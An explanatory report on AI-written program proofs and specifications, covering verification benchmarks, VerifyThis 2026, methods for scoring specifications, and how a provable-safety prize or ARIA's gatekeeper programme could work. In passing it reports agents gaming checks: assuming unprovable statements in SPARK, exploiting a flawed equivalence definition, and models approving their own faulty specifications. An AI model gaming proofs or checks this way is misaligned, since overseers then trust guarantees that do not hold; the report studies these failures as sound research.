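The loop invariant is that continuing from the current state always leads to the expected answer, so the last column never changes. When `cur` reaches 0, nothing is left to append, so `res` must be the answer. Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same one. Its whole proof took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

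The agent could not make the task easier the way Philipp's agent had in SPARK, because the final check rejected any proof that changed the theorem or assumed anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Half of the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes, and the slowest took 70 minutes, which is less than one round of VerifyThis.

Part of the jump from 14% to 100% comes from better conditions. GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus, whereas Opus 5.5 had up to three hours per theorem, 40 official checks, and unlimited private trials in Lean. But the choice of Lean explains little of the jump, because Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when Serbanuta and colleagues ran it under the benchmark's original Verus rules. The model's generation also mattered a great deal. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while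 its successor Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50.

The company had to restate every specification for its own tool before translating it, so the proofs are about the restated versions. It ran 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's tests, which include wrong answers that a good specification must reject. An AI agent compared another 169 with the originals one by one. For a further 178, the company reviewed only a sample of 40. These checks found no errors. Because Lean settles whether a proof is valid, human attention has moved to what the theorem means, where doubt remains.

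### Larger programs

*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) set a harder version of the same task. Li and Wang collected 159 Rust programs from nine areas, including graphs, matrices and text processing, and wrote the specifications by hand in Lean. The specifications use the definitions in Lean's mathematical library, so a program that factorises a matrix, for example, must satisfy the mathematical definition of a factorisation. Eight agents then tried to prove the programs correct, most with a limit of 100 tool calls per program.

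Opus 5.5 proved 116 of the 159 programs, or 73.0%. It proved 89.2% of the 93 smaller programs but only half of the 66 larger ones, which average 289 lines and often depend on named theorems. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9% overall.

Loops still require the most work. Li and Wang found that the largest tenth of the theorems in Opus 5.5's proofs contained almost half of all proof steps, and that most of these large theorems dealt with loops, recursion and invariants. They also found that the program proofs split into separate cases more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra's research-level Lean proof about fluid equations, because a program proof has to cover every branch the program can take.

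Knowledge of the tool also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, at first proved 17 programs. Li and Wang then gave it a guide with general advice, useful lemmas and templates for loop proofs, but no solutions, and let it retry its failures. It proved another 34. DeepSeek failed all 34 graph programs both before and after receiving the guide.

*Vero*, the benchmark that let agents prove specifications faulty, has 43 tasks, each on the scale of a whole repository (a project with many connected files). Together they contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. For example, a simple specification for a bank ledger is that a new account has a balance of zero. In one mode the agent writes the functions and the proofs, and in the other it receives the functions and writes only the proofs. The agent has 90 minutes for each repository, the same as a team in a VerifyThis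 round.

The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 repositories when it wrote the code itself and 25 when it did not. These results date from August 2026 and do not include Opus 5.5 or any version of GPT-6. When GPT-5.5 wrote the code itself, it proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a repository fails if even one proof is missing, and the average repository has 63 specifications. Most failures were in specifications that depend on a long chain of auxiliary lemmas. Agents that proved each specification separately got stuck on these, while nearly all completed repositories had a shared collection of lemmas.

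Agents can make a proof easier by writing the code themselves. They proved all 250 specifications when they could do this, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. In five cases, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one, which still met the specifications because these didn't cover speed. Such a change would probably come up in the judging at VerifyThis, where the 2019 questionnaire asked teams whether their program departed from the pseudocode.

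It would be a mistake to draw a line through all these percentages, because the tasks are so different:

| Study | What the AI system received | What it had to write | Limit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | a description in English | specification, program and proof | five attempts | 9.37% of combinations of task and verifier |
| *Vero* | specifications for a repository | programs and proofs | 90 minutes per repository | 27 of 43 repositories |
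| Serbanuta and colleagues | specification and program | proof | three hours and 40 official checks per theorem | all 1,007 problems |
| Li and Wang | specification and program | proof | 100 tool calls per program | 116 of 159 programs |

The last two rows cover the same model, Opus 5.5, and largely the same method of translating Rust into Lean, so the lower score in November does not mean that the model got worse after October. Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative. On Li and Wang's programs, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% with the same software and the same limit on tool calls. The rise to 73.0% is real progress at finding proofs, and it makes it very likely that current models would do far better than o3-mini on the old VerifyThis tasks.

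### AI tools at VerifyThis 2026

The onsite competition in Turin in April 2026 used new problems and human judges. Ayoun's call for participation allowed AI tools but left the judging criteria unchanged.

Of the 24 teams, The Steelmakers (Li-yao Xia and Jacques-Henri Jourdan, both of LMF) won the main prize. Marco Eilers and Jonáš Fiala came second. Nicolas Klose, who competed alone under the name NaginAI, won the new prize for the most impressive use of AI.

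This reveals little about what the AI tools contributed. VerifyThis lists the winners without their tools, and the organisers do not yet seem to have published a report on the event. Such a delay is not unusual, since the report on the 2012 competition appeared in 2015. For now it is unclear what Klose's entry did, and whether the overall winners used AI at all. Even the declarations may not settle this, because teams had to name their AI tools but did not have to say how much of the work the tools had done. A team that asked a model for one missing lemma could have made the same declaration as a team that pasted in the whole problem.

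Vladimir Gladshtein and Vitaly Kurin, who won one of the two student prizes, had other experience with AI systems for this kind of work. They co-wrote *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system called LeetProof, with Peter Müller of the VerifyThis steering committee and others. LeetProof turns an English problem into a specification and tests it on examples before writing any code. For each example, it also searches for other outputs that the specification would accept. In one case it found that a draft specification would have allowed a program that always returns "false", the same mistake that several human teams had made with relaxed prefixes in 2015. There is no evidence either way about whether the pair used anything like LeetProof in Turin.

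The competition could be a very good test of AI systems. VerifyThis asked contributors to keep their submitted problems private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the solutions in its training data, and the judges read specifications professionally. But every prize in 2026 went to a person or a pair of people, and the success of a team that combines people and AI does not show what the AI could have done alone. A separate entry from an agent given only the problem sheet and no human help would be far more informative. It would probably also be cheap, since Opus 5.5's Lean proofs for the contest problems cost a median of $1.20 each.

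### How much still depends on human expertise

In their report on the 2019 competition, Dross and colleagues argued that fully automatic verification could not prove detailed properties of a program's behaviour, and that human experts were needed to find a suitable form for the program, the specification and the invariants. This was a fair description of the tools at the time. It also partly explains why the competition was held between people, since the result depended on the user as well as the tool.

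The claim no longer holds in general for invariants and proofs. Nobody helped Opus 5.5 with the invariants for the 1,007 contest programs, many of which are comparable to the easier parts of a VerifyThis challenge. The results for repositories and for Li and Wang's larger programs show that large programs remain difficult, but the HAGRID challenge showed that they are difficult for people too.

Writing a working program stopped being the obstacle some time ago. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the contest problems on the first attempt when it only had to produce working code. Writing code that is also easy to verify is harder, and *Vero*'s agents had mixed success with it. Some of their substitutions helped, but in 17 cases an agent completed a repository with the supplied code and failed when it had to write its own.

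There is much less evidence on specifications. In the May results for the contest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that passed the tests for just under half of them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports that agents completed the whole task, from English to proof, for up to 96.2% of the usable problems in one benchmark, up from one in 161 in the original evaluation. But these problems are short functions from a standard programming test, and the agents judged whether the specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected the best system's work for errors. Philipp's SPARK project shows the risk of relying on such judgments, since its agents wrote specifications that missed serious mistakes.

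A VerifyThis problem would be a stricter test of this skill. In the monotonic-segments challenge, the English sentence about maximality was false for the organisers' own example. An agent would have to notice the conflict, choose a sensible reading and explain its choice. If it quietly proved a weaker statement, as The Refiners did, the verifier would still accept the proof. No published test has given a current AI system such a problem and had independent experts judge the specification.

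The recent tests also leave out some of what makes VerifyThis hard. Rust's ownership rules ensure that while one part of a program is changing a piece of data, no other part can touch it. The translation into Lean relies on this to turn the program into ordinary mathematical functions. A proof about a tree in C, by contrast, has to show that two links do not lead to the same place in memory. This difference may not matter much at the competition, because an AI system could choose its language, as human teams do.

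*Vero* leaves out concurrent protocols because they do not translate easily into Lean projects of moderate size. The contest problems are also sequential. In the 2018 lock challenge, an AI system could model the release of the lock, which changes two array entries, as a single step. The proof would be easier, and the verifier would accept it. To catch this simplification, a judge would have to know that on a real machine another thread can act between the two changes.

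## Can a machine score a specification?

As AI systems get better at finding proofs, more of the remaining difficulty lies in the specification. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, argue that the hard part is no longer how to prove something but what to prove. Having an expert read every specification would be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to score them by machine. Each of the main methods depends on something the machine cannot check:

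| Method | Procedure | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | run the specification on known right and wrong outputs, and count how many it accepts and rejects | the tests |
| Equivalence | prove that the specification means the same as a reference specification | the reference |
| AI judge | ask a language model whether the specification matches the English description | the model's judgement |
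| Asking the user | show the user examples on which candidate programs disagree, and ask which results are right | the user's answers |

### Testing on right and wrong outputs

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers and the test input is [3, 1, 2]. The right output is [1, 2, 3]. A tester picks four wrong outputs and checks whether three different specifications reject them:

| The output must be | [] | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 3] | [3, 2, 1] | Wrong outputs rejected |
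|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorted | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | 1 of 4 |
| sorted, with the same length as the input | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects | 2 of 4 |
| sorted, and a permutation of the input | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4 of 4 |

A permutation contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. All three specifications accept the right output. The tester has to check this too, because a specification that rejected everything would also score 4 of 4.

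The score depends on which wrong outputs the tester thought of. For example, a specification might require the output to be sorted, have the right length and contain only numbers from the input. It would reject every wrong output in the table except [1, 1, 3], so without that test it would get full marks.

Even the permutation specification can miss a requirement. Suppose the program has to sort customers by age and keep customers of the same age in their original order. If the input is Ana (30), Ben (25), Cleo (30), the specification accepts both "Ben, Ana, Cleo" and "Ben, Cleo, Ana", because both are sorted permutations, but only the first is right. More tests with plain numbers would not help, because two equal numbers look the same in either order. Somebody has to know about the requirement to write a test for it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* lists this requirement as "stability for ties"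 among the constraints that specifications tend to omit.

Still, tests find mistakes that experts overlook. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. The correct version also requires the result to contain every shared element.

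*VeriContest* reports a similar experience on a larger scale. Human experts had already reviewed the specifications of its roughly 1,000 problems, but running the postconditions on wrong outputs exposed 60 incomplete ones. One problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted the answer [−9, −8].

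Other researchers alter the program instead of its output. *KBSpec* (2026) scores a specification by the share of altered programs that fail verification against it. Filliâtre and colleagues did much the same by hand when they inserted errors into contest entries in 2011. This method needs a correct original program, because a specification that describes a bug in the original can still score well.

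Tests of outputs do not cover the precondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Type-checking* with a specification that accepted all the right outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, but whose precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. They wrote the example themselves, so it does not show how often AI systems make this mistake.

### How to run a specification

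To test a specification, a machine has to decide whether the specification accepts a given output. This can be difficult because a specification is a logical statement, not a program. For example, a machine cannot check a statement about all whole numbers by trying each one.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, developed a way round this for Verus, the verifier for Rust. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. An AI agent receives the problem in English, with fixed data types for the input and output, and writes a precondition and a postcondition. The evaluator then handles each test in up to two steps:

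1. Verus tries to prove that the specification accepts the test case, or that it rejects it.
2. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the test case.

The translation works when the specification only makes statements about limited ranges, such as "for every i from 0 to n − 1", which can become a loop. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature to handle sets, maps and statements about several variables at once. The original feature also proves that the Rust code matches the specification, but they left this proof out because it sometimes failed on code that was good enough for testing. The scores therefore also depend on an unverified translator. For at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote a specification that the evaluator could run and that passed every test, so requiring runnable specifications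 seems to exclude few problems.

Many of the tests come from "hacks". On Codeforces, a contestant can propose an input that might break somebody else's solution, and the website checks whether it does. Each hack provides one or two tests:

- If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the precondition must reject it.
- If the input is valid, the precondition must accept it. The postcondition must then accept or reject the attacked program's output, depending on whether Codeforces accepted it.

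People wrote these inputs to exploit real mistakes, which makes them better tests than random changes to an output. The researchers also don't have to write reference specifications. But Codeforces itself needs a program to check outputs, and when a problem has several right answers, that program is in effect a specification. Agarwal and colleagues reused Codeforces's verdicts, so their scores are only as reliable as those verdicts.

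### What the AI-written specifications got wrong

Each agent could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on a problem. It saw three sample tests, all of which a good specification should accept. To succeed, it had to pass every hidden test as well:

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
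| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Without the wrong inputs and outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have looked almost as good as Gemini. The bottom three models often failed because their specifications did not compile. Newer models would probably do better throughout.

The difficulty of the problems only partly explains the agents' failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single right answer for every input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them when it only had to write a Python program. It was also inconsistent across three attempts at the whole benchmark, writing a passing specification at least once for 439 problems but all three times for only 202.

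Four of the mistakes show how specifications went wrong in different directions:

| Task | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pair up numbers so that no pair has a common factor above 1 | GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even | accepted the pair 3 and 6 |
| Choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area | GPT-5.3-Codex required a rectangle, but not the smallest ratio | accepted 9 × 15 (ratio about 17.1) when 1 × 1 (ratio 16) was available |
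| Find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of n rectangles | GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini left out the promise that such a point exists | accepted three rectangles with no point in common as valid input |
| Count the grid points covered by circles | Gemini's specification computed the wrong total | rejected the right answer, 13, for a circle of radius 2 with a smaller one inside it |

The first two mistakes would let a verifier approve a wrong program. In the stick problem, the model had written a function for comparing the ratios, but the postcondition never used it. The third and fourth mistakes would prevent a correct program from passing, the third because no program can find a point that doesn't exist.

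A specification can also score badly because of a problem in the evaluator. Nair and colleagues ran four specification-writing systems, all based on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 189 tasks. Their evaluator recorded 469 failures, but 357 of these came with error messages from the evaluator. In one case, the task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The AI system's specification correctly required the output to be in strictly increasing order and have the same members as the input. It scored zero on all 20 tests because Lean could not find a procedure for deciding whether an output satisfied it.

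### Comparison with a reference

Unlike tests, a proof that two specifications are equivalent covers every case. In *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, an AI system receives an English description and writes a specification in Lean. It must then prove that this specification is equivalent to a reference specification it could not see while writing. If the reference requires customers of the same age to stay in their original order, a specification without that requirement cannot pass.

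*VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, includes the objection that scoring a specification against a correct reference has little practical value, because a developer who already had the reference would use it instead of asking for another specification. This is true of ordinary software development but matters less in a contest, where one reference could be used to score many entries.

The quality of the references is a more serious problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* is an audit of CLEVER by three AI agents and a team of researchers. In an earlier version, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, the agents' only task was to prove programs correct, but they kept finding errors in the specifications. The full audit found 81 flawed references, about half of CLEVER's total, including one with a faulty helper definition. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings.

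Many of the flaws were slips in notation. Nair and colleagues discuss CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base a, height h and result r. The intended meaning and the actual text were evidently these:

- Intended: (a = 0 → r = 0) and (a ≠ 0 → 2r/a = h)
- Written: a = 0 → (r = 0 and (a ≠ 0 → 2r/a = h))

The arrow means "if … then". In the written version, the whole requirement applies only when a = 0. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, the reference accepts the correct area, 3, but it also accepts 999. An AI system that writes the correct formula cannot prove it equivalent to this reference, so it gets no credit.

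A correct reference can also be unfair if the English has more than one reasonable reading. One CLEVER problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is allowed. Across all its attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems, according to the agents' own verdicts, which the researchers inspected. It could prove equivalence to the reference for only 67. Flawed references explain most of the gap, but 13 sound references matched none of Claude's specifications.

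The researchers tried to close this gap by asking Claude for every reasonable reading of each problem it had not yet matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 problems, and 15 of those specifications, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference. Guessing which reading the reference's author intended is evidently difficult, even with several tries.

Some proofs of equivalence are worthless. Write P(f, x) for "program f meets specification P on input x", and Q(f, x) for the same with specification Q. CLEVER requires a proof of this statement:

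For every f: (P(f, x) for every x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for every x).

Suppose specification P is sensible except that no output satisfies it when the input is the empty list, while no output satisfies Q on any input. Then no program meets either specification on every input. Both sides of the equivalence are false for every program, so P and Q count as equivalent although they have almost nothing in common. Claude produced two proofs that exploited this kind of flaw. The researchers suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them.

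The absence of a proof is also hard to interpret. For the task of adding x and y, one AI-written specification required the result to equal x + y, and the reference required result − x − y to equal 0. These are obviously equivalent, but Nair and colleagues' automatic search found no proof. They therefore count a failed search as inconclusive, not as evidence of a mistake.

Testing takes much less computing time. Feng and colleagues ran simple automatic tests on the references of both benchmarks. In VERINA, the tests found 13 defects in nine minutes of computing time, whereas checking equivalence with an AI prover took about eight hours and helped raise the total to 16. But simple tests can miss many defects. In CLEVER, they found 18 defective references, less than a quarter of the number the audit later found.

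### Two versions and no reference

If nobody has written a reference, one option is to generate several specifications and check whether they agree. The simplest way is to take a vote, but AI models often repeat the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program must return the last position whose element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Out of 30 specifications from one model, 8 contained the same mistake and only 5 were correct, so the faulty version won the vote. That version always allowed −1 as an answer. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], it would accept −1 as well as the right answer, which is 1 because 0 is smaller than 6.

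Dai and colleagues try to make the model less likely to repeat a mistake. Their system cuts the model's drafts into fragments and builds two small notations from them, so that the same statement has a different structure in each. The model then formalises the problem separately in each notation, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

They tested this on two sets of programming problems with small, cheap models. Accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs rejected 98.6% of buggy programs on one set and 96.2% on the other, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative method. In one case, disagreement also revealed an ambiguity in the task description.

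The method resembles the proposal, discussed for VerifyThis, that a second team should formalise a problem again from the English text. Here, however, the same model produces both versions. If it misinterprets the English sentence, the two versions could agree on the wrong meaning despite the change of notation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that only the user knows the intended meaning.

### An AI system as judge

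A language model can read a specification in any notation and needs neither tests nor a reference. VerifyThisBench relied on this when it asked each model to assess its own specifications, and the results were hard to trust. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often such a judge is wrong. They gave GPT-5.3-Codex its own specifications, together with the problem statements and a few examples, and compared its verdicts with their tests:

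| | Passed every test | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved about a quarter of the 191 specifications with a demonstrable mistake. Roughly one in seven of its approvals was wrong. Its 26 rejections of specifications that passed every test are harder to interpret, because those specifications could still be faulty.

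A judge is more useful if it has to support its verdict with evidence. In the CLEVER audit, agents had to give an argument or a counterexample whenever they called a reference flawed. A person can check, without trusting the agent, that 999 is the wrong area for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not contribute to the final list of 81 flaws, together identified 77 of them. But GPT-5.4 also objected to 8 of the 80 sound references, and in 5 of those cases the reference was one of several defensible readings.

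An agent can show that a specification is wrong by producing a counterexample. If it finds none, the specification may be right, or the agent may have missed a mistake. How far to trust its approval depends on how often it catches known mistakes in similar specifications, and somebody has to collect those mistakes first.

### Asking the person who knows

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, argues that only the user can say for certain whether a specification is correct, because nobody else knows what the user meant. For example, "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating such informal requests into statements a machine can check.

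These statements do not have to be complete specifications. Lahiri describes a range of options, from cheap and partial to demanding and complete:

- **Tests** fix the right output for particular inputs.
- **Code contracts** are conditions that the computer checks while the program runs.
- **Logical contracts** are specifications of the kind used at VerifyThis, which a verifier proves for all inputs.
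- **Domain-specific languages** are special notations for one type of task, from which a compiler generates a correct program.

The most relevant system in Lahiri's survey is TiCoder, which questions the user without requiring them to read a formula. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks whether a particular output is right. For example, if the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates.

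In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri also reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real Java bugs in one collection, and that a system called 3DGen turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into specifications and then into verified programs that read those formats. Lahiri co-wrote most of the research behind these examples, so independent replications would be valuable.

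TiCoder asks users only about differences between its candidate programs. If all the programs it generates for sorting customers by age keep customers of equal age in their original order, it won't ask whether that order matters. The requirement then stays out of the specification, and a later version of the program could violate it without failing a proof. Lahiri also notes that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. Users can also be wrong, or may not have thought about the case they are asked about.

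### What people still have to do

These methods could save the judges at VerifyThis a lot of time. With tests or a reference, most of the human effort goes into preparing each problem, and scoring another entry takes almost none. The same standard also applies to every entry, and the organisers can publish it and correct it afterwards.

Automatic scoring still requires substantial preparation. Researchers wrote 164 reference specifications by hand for *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), and verification experts reviewed each one. Researchers also still read the specifications they score. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) combines automatic measures with a manual classification because the automatic measures do not fully capture whether a specification matches its requirement.

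The benchmarks also depend on restrictions that VerifyThis does not impose. Agarwal and colleagues fix the language and the data types before the agent starts, and CLEVER fixes the form of the specification. At VerifyThis, one team may store a sequence as an array and another as a recursive list, so someone would have to translate every test into each team's representation, and mistakes in the translation would affect the scores. Nair and colleagues had this kind of problem even though all their specifications were in Lean.

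Most of the evidence so far concerns single functions that take an input and return an output. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that reacts to events as they arrive. A test of the queue lock from the 2018 competition would have to be a sequence of steps by several threads, and the tester would have to decide what counts as one step.

The casino contract shows why the source of a test's expected values matters. The contract pays a winner 200 where the legal text says 180. A tester who took the expected payout from the legal text would have caught the mismatch, but one who copied it from the program's output would have given full marks to the specification that contradicts the legal text.

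## How could a prize for provably safe systems be judged?

A provable-safety prize would pay for a system and a proof that it meets a stated safety property. It would raise the same problem as the casino contract, except that entrants could profit from any gap in the specification. Nobody seems to have run such a prize for AI systems, so the case for any particular design rests on proposals, recent experience in mathematics and a few small contests about blockchain code.

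### What the rules must fix in advance

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety guarantee from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, with either a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

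Suppose a prize asks for a warehouse robot that is never moving when it touches a person. The organisers' world model might contain these assumptions:

- The robot drives at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows down by 2 metres per second every second.
- It detects people from 6 metres away.
- People walk at no more than 2 metres per second.

After detecting someone, the robot travels 1 metre while it reacts and another metre while it brakes, which takes 1.5 seconds in total. A person walking towards it covers at most 3 metres in that time. Between them they cover at most 5 metres, so the robot stops before they meet, and a verifier could confirm this. But a person running at 4 metres per second would cover 6 metres, and the robot would still be moving when they collided. The proof would still be valid, because its model only includes people moving at up to 2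 metres per second.

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the specification, so the rules must also require the robot to do some work.

If entrants could supply their own world model, they could make the proof easy by assuming that people stand still. The organisers must therefore provide the model or judge it. They could train one on data, but Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. A model of the warehouse could be right nearly all the time and wrong mainly about people who run. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that a verifier can analyse and whose error researchers can measure.

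Dalrymple and colleagues explain how such an error would weaken the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps, but only 37% for 1,000. The proof does not establish the size of ε, so the organisers would have to estimate it or decide who does.

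They would also have to name the proof checker, its version and the assumptions it may accept. Otherwise an entrant could assume the statements it could not prove, as Philipp's agent did in SPARK.

Human judges could rate the systems themselves or review their specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people want in every context. A panel that rates each system by intuition provides only a level 1 specification. Hand-written specifications of limited properties are at level 3, and specifications that an AI system assembles from parts audited by people are at level 5. Judges who read specifications, as at VerifyThis, would help reach the higher levels, while a machine checked the systems themselves.

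### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, supports this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has a budget of about £60 million, according to its director's profile at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA changed course because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, that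 money was originally meant for a single non-profit organisation.

The programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified controllers for physical systems such as power grids. It starts with cybersecurity, where HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, set a precedent. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter.

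Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them and counterexamples to them. Another part deals with who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. A prize jury would have to do much the same work on a smaller scale.

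Ammann mentions one type of specification that limits how much a system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This is sensible for a power grid, where blackouts can occur without any AI. As a prize rule, it would have the same gap as the warehouse specification, because a system that does nothing would meet it.

The plan also leaves open how much people can rely on the AI agents themselves. Ammann says that ARIA will keep monitoring how well AI alignment methods work as the systems improve.

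### Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

Many dangers that a safety prize might address lie outside software. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about physical outcomes are out of reach in the near term.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but this did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

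Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data to start such a simulation. A Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about a million times as much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker makes a similar objection and adds that verified software is welcome but cannot replace other work on AI safety.

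Even a correct proof might not describe the machine that was actually built. Someone who receives a DNA synthesiser with a proof attached cannot easily tell whether its circuits match those in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. Ammann lists this difficulty among the programme's open problems. A prize for software could largely avoid it because the organisers could compile the winning program themselves, but for a robotics prize they would need to inspect the robots.

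A critic whose reply appears alongside Dickson's post objects that the post attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but not a simulation of a body. This is a good reply for that narrow goal. But Dickson also quotes the same paper's more ambitious aim of keeping the risk of harmful applications of any sequence below a set limit, which a list cannot do.

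Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, made a different argument in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro said engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Untrusted AI systems could propose designs with proofs, and trusted programs could check the proofs with little computation. Omohundro said the priority was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. Another participant replied that a hostile AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

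Omohundro also passed on a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. They have, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. This is consistent with Dickson's view, which was that AI would help with proofs but probably not much with models and specifications. There is still little evidence on either of the last two.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that a strong guarantee is achievable. They also argue that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could plan reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That argument is weaker, because an attacker needs a model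 good enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. However, software solves many instances of NP-complete problems quickly, so this result alone does not rule out useful proofs. A speaker in *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting what a neural network has learned as ordinary Python code, then proving that code correct in Dafny. The example was a network that adds numbers, a task whose specification everybody agrees on.

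### How far people agree on the statement

What matters most for a prize is whether experts already agree on a formal statement of the goal. The four targets below run from near-complete agreement to almost none:

| Target | Is there an agreed formal statement? | What a valid proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | yes | almost nothing |
| Memory safety of a program | largely, and the same one for every program | whether the program is useful, and whether the hardware behaves as modelled |
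| A warehouse robot that stops in time | possible for one setting | whether the setting matches the model |
| An AI assistant that does no harm | no | most of the question |

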